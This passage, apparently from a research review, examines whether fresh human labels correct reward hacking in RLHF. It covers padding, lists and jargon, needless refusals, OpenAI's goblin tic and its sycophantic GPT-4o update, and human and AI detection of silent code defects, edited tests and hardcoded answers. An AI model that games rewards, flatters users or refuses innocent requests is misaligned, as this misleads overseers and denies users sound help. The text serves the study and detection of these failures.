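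Hahm and colleagues then ran further rounds, pooling all the labels and restarting from the initial policy each time. The word spread just as fast in the second and third rounds, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth. By then answer quality was also improving more slowly.

The fresh labels helped indirectly. Once almost every answer contained "AI", most new comparisons had the word in both answers, so they only diluted the earlier comparisons that favored it. Dilution is a fragile remedy, because in a separate test the bias reappeared when just 5% of comparisons had the word only in the winning answer.

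Comparisons between answers that differ in little except the word "AI" would address the error directly. When Hahm and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 such pairs, it chose the version without the word 79% of the time.

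## Which exploits can a labeler see on the page, and do fresh labels remove them?

Padding, decorative formatting and needless refusals should be the easiest exploits for fresh labels to correct, because an ordinary reader can see them. When fresh labels fail to correct them, the reason is rarely that labelers didn't notice. Labelers often see the habit and choose the answer anyway, and some habits look wrong only to someone who has read thousands of answers.

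### Padding

Padding earns reward because longer answers tend to contain more information, and length is one of the easiest features for a reward model to learn.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward gain in early open RLHF experiments came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of comparisons: human judgements of long answers to questions, votes on a technical forum, and synthetic comparisons of chat replies. They then grouped answers of similar length and calculated how much the reward had risen within each group. On the human-labelled questions, only 2% of the gain remained when length was held roughly constant. The other 98% came from writing longer answers, as the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens. The share that remained was 27% for the chat replies and 53% for the forum, where the starting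 answers were already close to the length limit.

Singhal and colleagues also discarded the reward model and paid the policy for length alone:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

With a target of 156 tokens, the length reward is 0.5 for a 78-token answer and 1 for a 156-token answer. On the human-labelled questions, judges preferred the length-trained policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On the chat replies, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges were AI models, not people, and may have favored longer answers themselves, so this is better evidence about reward models than about human preferences. Length alone doesn't explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers than the length-trained policy did (141 tokens against 118), but they won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues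 suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy filled the space with description.

In these older results, the human labels favored longer answers only slightly: always choosing the longer answer would have matched them 56% of the time. Yet among answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The model had turned a slight preference into its main rule, apparently because it learned little from most comparisons and relied on a minority of easy ones in which the longer answer won.

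Fresh labels can correct padding when it comes from a reward model that exaggerates a mild human preference for length, but not when it comes from labelers who themselves prefer padded answers.

Suppose a policy pads 20% of its answers, and a developer trains it with β = 0.1. The formula from the toy case gives these results for padded and unpadded answers that are otherwise equally good.

| Reward model and labelers | Score for padding | Padded answers after training |
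|---|---|---|
| Labelers pick the padded answer 55% of the time; the reward model exaggerates | +1.0 | Practically all |
| Same labelers; fresh labels have made the reward model accurate | +0.2 | 65% |
| New instructions: labelers ignore length and pick it 50% of the time | 0 | 20% |
| New instructions: labelers mark padding down and pick it 30% of the time | −0.85 | Practically none |

Fresh labels reduce padding, but the policy still pads two-thirds of its answers. A 55% preference for padded answers is hard to notice in a batch of comparisons, yet training makes padding common because it reinforces whichever answers score higher.

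To find out which cause is at work, a developer has to compare the reward model's choices with people's on pairs of answers that differ only in the habit. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did this for padding, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. An AI model rewrote answers to add one feature at a time, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, a feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. People mildly disliked answers with these habits when the answers were otherwise alike, while the reward models scored them higher, which points to a prediction gap.

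As a remedy, that study added synthetic training pairs that marked the exaggerated answer as worse. This cut the reward models' disagreement with people by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but by only 3 for length. None of these experiments collected new human labels on the answers of a policy that pads and then measured the padding after retraining, so the case for using fresh labels against padding rests more on the mechanism than on a direct test.

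### What happens when developers correct for length

A statistical correction is meant to remove the influence of length without new labels. The baseline in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) was an ordinary reward model built on Google's Gemma 2. It picked the answer people preferred 81% of the time when that answer was the longer of the two, but only 48% of the time, slightly below chance, when it was the shorter.

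Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone. They then retrained the reward model to match the human labels while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. The two agreement rates became 69% and 66%, and overall accuracy barely changed. A flat penalty per token is crude because, in the fitted curve, reward rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in some cases dipped.

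The method can't separate mistaken preferences for length from justified ones. Zhao and colleagues concede that people often favor detailed answers for good reason and that some users ask for them. A correction that removes the link between length and reward also removes the part that reflects useful detail.

Some developers have already overcorrected for verbosity. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model compared a wrong answer with a right one, which was written in a normal version of about 170 words and a wordy version of about 480. An older model did no better than chance when the right answer was of normal length, but much better when it was wordy. Several of the newest models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a bias toward verbosity, did worse when the right answer was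 wordy and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above it.

Fein and colleagues reduced the error in both directions. They averaged the reward model's internal activations for wordy answers and for concise ones, took the difference, and removed that component before the model computed its score. This works for habits that a single direction in the activations captures well, which was not the case for sycophancy.

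A successful length correction can also push the policy into a different exploit. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with a length penalty of up to 8 points per 100 tokens. Average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its stated confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. A length penalty gives the policy a reason to stop hedging, because hedges add words.

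Replacing padding with confident wrong answers is bad for a developer who relies on labelers, because labelers can spot padding far more easily.

Penalising length could encourage flattery too. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the prompt. But flattery did not change significantly in the training experiment.

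Developers can miss such effects because they usually test the correction on a fixed set of answers. One published method cut the average correlation between length and reward across all answers from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same question, the four strongest reward models Lamparth and colleagues tested now favored shorter ones, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. The correlation within each question is the one that matters, because policy training compares answers to the same question. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward model biases and found none that reported enough to show it had removed a bias without creating another. They recommend training a policy against the corrected reward model and measuring the length, confidence and flattery of its answers together.

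### Lists, headings and jargon

Formatting is plainly visible to the labeler, and it earns reward in much the same way as length. Steps and comparisons are often clearer in a list, so lists tend to accompany good answers. A policy can then add bullet points to an argument that needs connected sentences.

With lists, though, reward models and people mostly agree. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examined a sample of 2,500 training comparisons and found that when only one answer had structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When structure was the main difference between two answers, the reward models chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in only about 15%. Fresh labels from the same people would largely confirm the reward models' preference for structure.

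Fresh labels would also preserve the incentive to overuse lists. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 65.5% preference for lists corresponds to a reward difference of 0.64 points. With β at 0.1, that is enough to take a policy from using lists in 30% of its answers to using them in more than 99%, if the answers are otherwise equal. The labelers' choices don't support that much list use, because they preferred the list in only about two-thirds of comparisons. A reward model that gives every list the same bonus doesn't capture which comparisons those were.

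In the training sample, people chose the answer with more jargon 54.4% of the time, but when researchers added jargon to an otherwise unchanged answer, the reward models disagreed with people in more than half the cases. A plausible reason is that jargon in ordinary answers often comes with real expertise, so the reward models learned to credit the jargon itself. Comparisons that separate jargon from expertise can correct this, which fits the large improvement after retraining.

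The same retraining increased the reward models' disagreement with people about lists from 12.6% to 17.3%. If the developer considers people's liking for lists legitimate, the retraining made the models worse at predicting it. If the developer thinks people are wrong to favor lists, the change was in the right direction, and the developer should tell labelers so. It would help to explain when a list is useful, such as when the reader must follow steps in order, because a blanket rule against lists would make recipes and installation guides worse.

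### Needless refusals

Refusals are even harder to overlook. Suppose a user asks how to kill a Python process, meaning stop a frozen program, and the policy replies that it can't help with violence. Any labeler who understands the question will see the failure. Whether they record it depends on what they are asked to judge.

If labelers are asked to choose the less harmful reply, refusing is a safe strategy for the policy. On a dangerous request, a refusal might win 95% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward lead of 2.9 points. On the Python question, neither reply does any harm, so the refusal wins about half the time and scores about the same as the other reply. A policy that refuses every request therefore earns nearly the highest reward available, and more labels of this kind will only reinforce that.

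Labelers can see the problem when they are asked which reply is more helpful. The refusal might then win 2% of comparisons on the Python question, which would put its reward 3.9 points below the other reply's. A reward model that can tell innocent requests from dangerous ones learns to reward refusals only for the dangerous ones.

A reward model that can't distinguish dangerous requests from innocent ones learns a blend of the preferences for each. If the two kinds of comparison are equally common, refusals win 48.5% overall and score close to zero. If 70% of the comparisons concern innocent requests, refusals win 30% and score −0.85. Adding helpfulness labels then reduces refusals on dangerous requests too. The most informative labels to add are those on innocent requests that look dangerous, because they teach the reward model to tell the two kinds of request apart.

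Anthropic's early chat models had a milder version of this problem. They recommended professional help to anyone who expressed displeasure, and training on more ordinary requests partly fixed this.

Labelers may also disagree about which requests are dangerous. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, reanalysed people's ratings of how harmful prompts were. Dropping the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts and moved the average rating by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Whether a refusal looks needless can therefore depend on who rates the prompt.

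Raters can also disagree about what "helpful" means. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another practical. Each can apply their own meaning consistently, so asking the same person twice won't reveal the disagreement. Written definitions with worked examples are likely to help with refusals more than another batch of labels collected under the old instructions.

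### Habits that show only in aggregate

Labelers usually judge one answer, or two side by side, so they miss faults that appear only across many answers. For example, readers may enjoy a joke the first time and be sick of it by the tenth. Ten labelers who each see it once will all approve, the reward model will correctly predict their approval, and the policy will learn to tell the joke to everyone.

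Rare habits are also hard to detect in small samples. If a phrase goes from appearing in 1 answer in 10,000 to 2.75 in 10,000, a labeler who reads 100 answers has less than a 3% chance of seeing it even after the increase. A program that counts the phrase in a million answers will find about 100 instances before the change and 275 after, and that difference is far too large to be chance.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) describes a case of this kind. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to investigate its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had run into a few goblins and gremlins asked the team to check those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming, since a single "little goblin"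 in a metaphor was harmless and could even be charming.

With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger increase. A second analysis traced much of it to people who had selected ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose standing instructions were to be an enthusiastic, playful mentor who undercuts pretension. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Responses with the personality therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as responses without it.

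The instructions explained only part of the habit, so the team looked at training. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the audited datasets, so a check of one dataset could easily have missed the pattern.

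OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions of the creatures also increased in answers without them, at nearly the same relative rate. The post describes a loop that could spread a habit this way. The reward favors playful answers, some of which contain the tic, so the policy produces the tic more often. Developers then train a model to imitate some of the policy's answers, and that model becomes more likely to produce the tic too. A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so someone still has to read the passages that a word count flags.

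OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favored the creatures, and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex against mentioning them.

The post attributes the goblin habit to the Nerdy personality reward but doesn't specify what produced the reward's scores. They could have come from human ratings, a reward model trained on such ratings, or an AI grader, so the case isn't evidence that human labelers liked goblins. The case does show that a habit can outlast the reward that created it, because old outputs had already entered the training data. None of the fixes OpenAI lists included collecting new preference labels.

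Labelers could catch the more common habits if they judged sets of answers. If a habit appears in 5% of answers, a set of 20 has a 64% chance of containing it at least once and a 26% chance of containing it at least twice. Readers start to find it odd the second time they see it. A habit as rare as 1 answer in 10,000 can be found only by counting how often it appears across many answers.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

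Flattery is visible in a single answer, but the person being flattered may not judge it well. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But they can also favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and the post doesn't separate the effect of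 the ratings from that of the other changes.

Before launch, a small group of users tried the new version in an A/B test, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. But some of the expert testers who talk with each new model said that its behavior felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about tone and style, and OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, but none of the tests that could block a launch measured sycophancy either. OpenAI followed the users' ratings and released the update.

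The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

Thumbs ratings are about as fresh as human labels get, since real users are rating the current model's replies to their own questions. In this case they probably strengthened the exploit. A thumbs-up means that a user liked a reply, and people can like a reply that encourages a bad decision.

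Flattery seems to sway people less when it is aimed at someone else. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people who read flattering and neutral replies to someone else's opinion preferred the flattering one about half the time, so their labels would neither reward nor penalise flattery. AI evaluators chose the flattering reply in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, so replacing human labelers with AI ones could make this exploit worse.

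OpenAI's planned changes mostly concerned what its reviewers should look for. The company promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to treat personality problems as reason to block a launch even when user ratings are good, and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned an opt-in trial phase to hear directly from users.

### Dating a shortcut from the training record

If OpenAI had compared each version with the last on a long list of habits, it might have caught the goblins sooner. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried to automate that kind of comparison in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In rubric-based training, an AI judge scores each answer against a written list of criteria. Wang and colleagues added a second judge that gave a bonus for a planted habit: certain words, a friendly closing, a particular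 format, or praise of the answer itself. Because they recorded the original score and the bonus separately, they knew when the policy had started optimizing for the bonus.

The policy learned the planted habit in six of eight training runs, and the harm could be large. On a set of health questions, ordinary rubric training raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

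The policy picked up habits sooner when they accompanied good answers early in training. On the health questions, friendly closings were about as common in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and the policy was exploiting them by step 68. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, and the policy didn't exploit it until step 460. Padding and lists have the same advantage as friendly closings because they tend to accompany good answers.

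Wang and colleagues then gave an AI agent the training record without the separate scores, and did not tell it which habit to look for. The agent could read the prompts, rubrics, answers and total reward at each step, and write small programs to analyse them.

In one successful search, the agent sampled answers from early, middle and late in training and noticed that later ones often ended by inviting the user to "feel free" to ask more. It measured how common the phrase was at several steps, then read densely around the steps where it was rising. It dated the onset to step 91, which matched the reference date, defined as the step by which the bonus and the habit had both passed set thresholds.

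In five of the six runs, the best version of the agent gave a date within 16 steps of the reference date. In the sixth, its date was 82 steps late, but the format habit grew so gradually in that run that different thresholds put its onset anywhere from step 301 to step 443, a range that includes the agent's date. Simpler monitors that examined 16 evenly spaced steps one at a time raised no alarm in three of the six runs, and showing them the reward didn't help. An answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks fine on its own, and a monitor can detect the change only by comparing steps.

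The agent misdated the onset when it skipped the middle of the record. In an exploratory run with a different underlying model, it compared little more than the first and last steps, saw that the habit was everywhere by the end, and dated the onset to step 631. The reference date was step 116, so the agent had found the point where the habit was obvious, more than 500 steps after it began.

The agent can also find when a habit started but misidentify the habit. One version placed the start of self-praise on the health questions at step 459, one step from the reference, but described the habit as a formatting template. A developer who trusted that description would have fixed the wrong thing. Every run in this test contained a planted habit, so the test did not measure the false alarm rate for ordinary training.

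People could see these habits once they knew what to look for. Five of the paper's authors each rated 120 answers from before, around and after the onset. They had a definition of the habit but didn't know which training step each answer came from. At least four of the five agreed on 84% of the answers. Experts who built the experiment are a favorable case, but the result suggests first comparing training steps to find a candidate habit, then describing it to labelers and collecting labels on pairs of answers that differ in it.

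### Choosing between labels, instructions and counts

Comparing pairs of answers that differ only in the suspected habit also shows how to fix it. If labelers reject the habit but the reward model scores it highly, more labels will help. If labelers like it too, the developer has to decide whether they are right and, if not, change the instructions or correct the scores. If labelers don't mind it in any one answer but it keeps becoming more common, the developer needs evidence from many outputs.

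| Exploit | What labelers do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Padding or jargon that the reward model overrates | Mostly reject it in matched pairs | More labels, on pairs that differ in the habit |
| Padding or lists that people like | Choose it | New instructions, or a statistical correction with checks for new exploits |
| Needless refusals | See them, but may not have to judge helpfulness | New instructions, plus labels on innocent requests that look dangerous |
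| Flattery | Often enjoy it, especially as its target | New instructions, outside judges and a dedicated test |
| Verbal tics | Find each one harmless | Counts across versions, then changes to the reward and training data |

Counting requires a baseline from before the habit began, so developers have to keep samples from old versions. They also have to keep those samples out of the next model's training data until someone has checked them, because training on samples that contain the habit can help spread it.

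## How often do people catch bugs in code that appears to work?

A program can read well, run without an error message and pass all its tests, yet give wrong answers on inputs nobody tried. Training that rewards a policy for passing simple tests can make such programs more common. A labeler can see padding by reading the response, but to find this kind of bug they have to work out what the program should do in a particular case and then check what it does.

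*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) measured how often people catch bugs in code that appears to work. The 36 participants could all program in Python, and each had six short tasks to complete with an AI coding agent, which wrote one function per task. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen the list of requirements. They could submit the code only after it passed automatic checks, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

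The researchers controlled what the agent wrote. Each participant received two correct programs, two with a visible failure, and two with a silent defect. A visible failure made the checks fail and came with a comment that pointed out the problem. Participants readily noticed these failures. A silent defect broke a requirement but passed the checks. Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 tasks with a recorded outcome.

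### A billing program that ignores refunds

One task asked for a function that totals each member's bill from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. Refunds should reduce the total, while cancelled charges should not affect it. The agent's faulty version ignored both.

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| One approved charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
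| An approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $30 | $50 | $50 |
| An approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

Both versions pass the test with a cancelled charge, which looks careful because it covers a special case from the requirements. Only a test with a refund exposes the defect. A participant could also find it by reading the code and noticing that nothing subtracts refunds.

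Nine of the 12 people who received this faulty version fixed it, the best result for any task. Only one of 12 fixed a function that was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room. The function also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00, because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Success on the other four tasks ranged from 25% to 50%. Participants' average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5 out of 5.

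For a reward model, this spread matters more than the average. Suppose each faulty program is a little shorter and neater than the correct one. As in the earlier example, labelers choose the faulty program 65% of the time when they miss the bug and 10% of the time when they notice it. If the success rates above were detection rates, labelers would choose the billing program in 24% of comparisons and the class-merging program in about 60%, which would train the reward model to penalize the billing bug and favor the class-merging bug.

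### Where the checking broke down

Most participants who missed a defect had tried to check the code, and in 65 of the 71 tasks they went beyond the required checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got.

| How the task ended | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in general terms, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a real requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 |
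| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

More than half of the failures came from general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code without saying what to look for. Other participants started from the requirements. One noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the program ignored capital letters, tried that case and saw it fail.

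In five tasks, participants had evidence of the defect in front of them and still missed it. In the billing task, this would mean entering a charge and an equal refund, seeing a total of $50, and not noticing that it should be $0. To catch such a defect by running the program, a person has to know what the output should be.

A labeler only has to notice a defect, not repair it. Participants did slightly better by that standard, recognising the problem in 32 of the 71 tasks (45%).

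Participants' confidence was almost no guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A developer who discarded the labels that labelers felt unsure about would therefore keep most of the mistakes. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.1 on tasks where they caught the defect and 3.5 where they missed it, but finding a bug may itself have made them feel more thorough.

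Participants fixed silent defects in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their first three programs had performed. They were no more likely to go beyond the required checks in the second round, but their checks more often addressed a specific requirement (63% of tasks, up from 50%), and they recognised more of the defects that their tests exposed. One participant said that failing a task they had felt good about made them suspect a trap. Every participant received the feedback, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice.

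A recent visible failure may also have made people more careful. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 tasks when a correct program came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

The 39% figure could be too high or too low for paid labelers comparing answers, because these participants were users trying to finish a job. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. Labelers might get firmer instructions to look for errors, but they might also have less time. The participants also had some advantages: they were warned that the checks were incomplete, the programs were short, and an obvious failure in each round reminded them that the agent made mistakes. The study is more useful for showing how people can check a program,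 feel confident and still miss the fault.

### How much does expertise help?

Participants who rated themselves as beginners fixed 16.7% of silent defects, compared with 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced ones. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, and each saw two silent defects, so their rates amount to about 2 successes in 12 tasks and 8 in 14. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

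Expertise gave no benefit in a larger study where participants judged code by reading it. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) surveyed 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result breaks some rule. Participants read a function and an AI-written assertion about it, then judged whether the assertion was correct.

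One function returned the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right result is [1], but a faulty assertion expected [1, 1]. Only 10% of the people who saw that assertion recognised it as wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function accepted it.

Over all the functions, participants judged 74% of correct assertions and 49% of incorrect ones accurately. They approved the other 51% of incorrect assertions, which is their false positive rate. If half the assertions in a batch were wrong, about 41% of those that participants approved would be wrong too:

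0.51 / (0.51 + 0.74) ≈ 0.41

Neither programming experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy. One possible reason the two studies differ is that Dissanayake's participants had to decide what to test, which gave experts more room to use what they knew than a single line of logic does. The studies also relied on self-reported expertise, which is a rough measure.

Explanations didn't make up for a lack of expertise. Kaufman and Murali showed some participants a plain English comment describing what the assertion did. Accurate comments didn't significantly improve their judgements. When the comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, participants were less accurate than those with an accurate comment and more confident than those with no comment. Language models usually explain the code they write, so labelers often read such a description before they judge the program.

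Developers did much better in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024), where they compared pairs of programs, as labelers do in RLHF. The study used 18 software developers, nearly all with more than two years of programming experience. Three developers judged each pair, and their majority view scored 85% on which program was correct and 75% on which was more efficient. On security, they rated 74% of pairs as equal. Their notes suggest this was because they could test correctness by hand, whereas efficiency and security were harder to judge without specialist knowledge. Expertise may therefore matter most for faults that an ordinary test run doesn't reveal.

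### Does more time find more bugs?

Dissanayake's participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Finding a bug lengthens the task because people then have to fix it and test the repair, so the difference doesn't mean that participants who missed the defect would have resolved it with another five minutes.

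Kaufman and Murali's experiment avoids that problem, because participants only had to give a verdict. They took 123 seconds on average when they correctly rejected a faulty assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. With correct assertions, right and wrong verdicts took about the same time. Detecting an error seems to take longer than overlooking it, but neither study assigned people to work quickly or slowly, so people may slow down once something looks wrong.

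Across the six programming tasks, spending more time also didn't always mean catching more bugs. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the class-merging program, which only one of them fixed, and 6.1 minutes on the billing program, which most fixed. The extra time helped little if nobody tested back-to-back classes.

A developer could measure the effect of time by randomly assigning labelers either 5 or 15 minutes per program and comparing how many known bugs each group finds. On-screen activity would be a poor substitute for this test. Dissanayake's participants spent 62% of the time not typing in tasks where they resolved the defect, compared with 43% in tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during those pauses, so a labeling company that rewarded constant activity could discourage the work it needs.

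### Running the code helps only if a test reaches the fault

Suppose a bug affects 1% of a program's possible inputs. A labeler who tries 10 random inputs has about a 10% chance of triggering it, and one who tries 100 has about a 63% chance. Choosing inputs based on the requirements can find bugs with far fewer tests. For example, a single test with a charge and an equal refund exposes the billing defect, which even a thousand tests without refunds would miss.

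Bugs are easier to catch when a labeler can compare two programs. If the labeler runs both on the same refund and one returns $0 while the other returns $50, the labeler knows at least one is wrong without first working out the right answer. This works only if the programs don't share the fault and the labeler tries an input that triggers it. If both programs ignore refunds, both return $50 and the labeler sees no difference.

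Even tests written by experienced developers miss some bugs. SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI systems fix problems in open-source software, accepts a fix if it passes tests from the project's developers. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, that involved changing a function that makes text safe to display on a web page. Another function, which turns web addresses into links, needed a matching change. A fix that left out the second change still passed every test, because the tests checked only the first function's output.

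*SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes tests that never run the affected code from tests that run it but check too little. In the billing example, a test without a refund never runs the faulty code. A test with a refund runs it but still passes if it checks only that the total isn't negative.

Estimates of how many faulty repairs pass tests vary with the systems tested and how strictly researchers check the repairs. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review of 251 repairs by an early GPT-4 agent, which found that 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests. Another study of three systems on a checked subset of SWE-bench found that, on average, 7.8% of passing repairs were wrong. The *SWE-ABS* team used AI to write harder tests, partly by creating plausible but wrong repairs and looking for tests that would reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the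 new tests rejected about 20% of the repairs that had previously passed (2,184 of 11,041).

Stricter tests can also reject good code. Before its main evaluation, *SWE-ABS* inspected all 500 tasks, found that new tests for 53 of them depended on details of the reference solution, and revised or removed those tests. Otherwise, a valid program that solved the problem differently could fail, and a developer who used the results as gold labels would train the reward model to prefer code that imitates the reference solution. The 20% figure also depends on the remaining tests being correct.

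Even when people can run a program, they judge it on more than correctness. BigCodeArena lets users run and interact with programs by two AI models before choosing between them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined 66 pairs of models there and found that in 27 of them, or 41%, neither model won more than about 60% of the decisive votes. In Chatbot Arena, a similar site for general conversation, the share was 17.6%. Some of the BigCodeArena models may have been equally good. But people also care about how readable a program is, how fast it runs and how its interface looks, so a user can see a small bug and still prefer the program that has it.

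### Exploits that take five minutes or more than an hour

In the experiments so far, someone judged a short piece of code. Labelers may also have to judge a whole session in which an agent reads files, runs commands, edits tests and reports success. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* introduced TRACE, a collection of 517 such sessions, in January 2026. An AI model wrote the sessions and people checked them. Some sessions contain one or more of 54 kinds of reward exploit, and the rest contain only honest work.

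Three annotators with at least two years of industry experience rated how difficult it was to establish whether a session contained an exploit.

| Rating | What detection takes |
|---|---|
| 1, very easy | Less than five minutes; the exploit is apparent at first inspection |
| 2, easy | A few minutes and a brief look at outputs or behavior |
| 3, medium | About 15 minutes, perhaps comparing expected with actual behavior |
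| 4, hard | At least 30 minutes of careful review |
| 5, very hard | More than an hour, expertise the annotator lacks, or information from outside the session |

The scale combines time with knowledge, but at the top, extra time can't replace knowledge. An annotator who doesn't understand a trading system may gain little from another hour with its code. Even an expert can't find the decisive fact if it isn't in the record. A labeler who has ten minutes to compare two sessions has only five for each, which is enough to catch the exploits at the bottom of the scale.

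TRACE covers more than 37 technical fields, including finance and commerce (13.6% of sessions), machine learning (11.6%) and embedded devices (10.9%). Sessions run from 14 to 49 messages and average about 26. A labeler who knows one field well would therefore often have to judge work in another, and read a long exchange to do so.

The annotators' ratings measure the effort needed to detect an exploit, not the share of exploits that people would miss in ordinary labeling. These annotators were well qualified, earned $20 an hour and knew that they were evaluating examples of reward hacking. A labeler who is asked only which of two agents was more helpful might never start the 30-minute search that a "hard" exploit requires.

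AI models had difficulty with the same sessions. GPT-5.2, the best model tested, scored 45% for detection when it read one session at a time and 63% when it compared several. Models were better at spotting mechanical exploits, such as changes to the tests, than exploits that technically satisfied a request but defeated its purpose. They also tended to clear a session if the user had accepted the work, so a careless approval could mislead the next reviewer.

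*EvilGenie* (2025) found that an AI judge was highly effective at recognising unambiguous cheating on programming problems, such as writing the expected test answers directly into the code. Extra hidden tests added little. This result is more favorable than the previous one but compatible with it, because a reader can often recognise that kind of cheating from the code alone, without working out what the user really wanted.

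Sometimes the submission doesn't contain enough information for any reader to detect an exploit. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, gave AI agents permission to exploit the scoring of research tasks. A panel of three language models then reviewed only the submitted code and the reported score. It missed 33 of 505 confirmed reward-hacking runs, or 6.5%, mostly in tasks where it was hard to tell an exploit from legitimate work by looking at the final product. The real miss rate could be higher, because another AI panel helped to confirm the exploits, and any exploit that both panels missed isn't among the 505.

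That figure is for AI reviewers, and people might miss more or fewer. But even expert, patient human reviewers would lack the same evidence the AI reviewers lacked if they saw only the submission. Huang and colleagues recommend keeping the measurement outside the agent's control and recomputing results independently.

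## How often do people catch fabricated citations and confident wrong reasoning?

Anyone with a search engine can find out whether a cited paper exists, so a fabricated citation is much easier to check than most faulty code. Many fabricated citations still go unnoticed because readers rarely look them up.

A search also won't reveal every bad citation. The source may exist but not support the claim, and people have to read it to find out. An answer may also quote its source accurately but leave out opposing evidence, which usually only someone who knows the field will notice.

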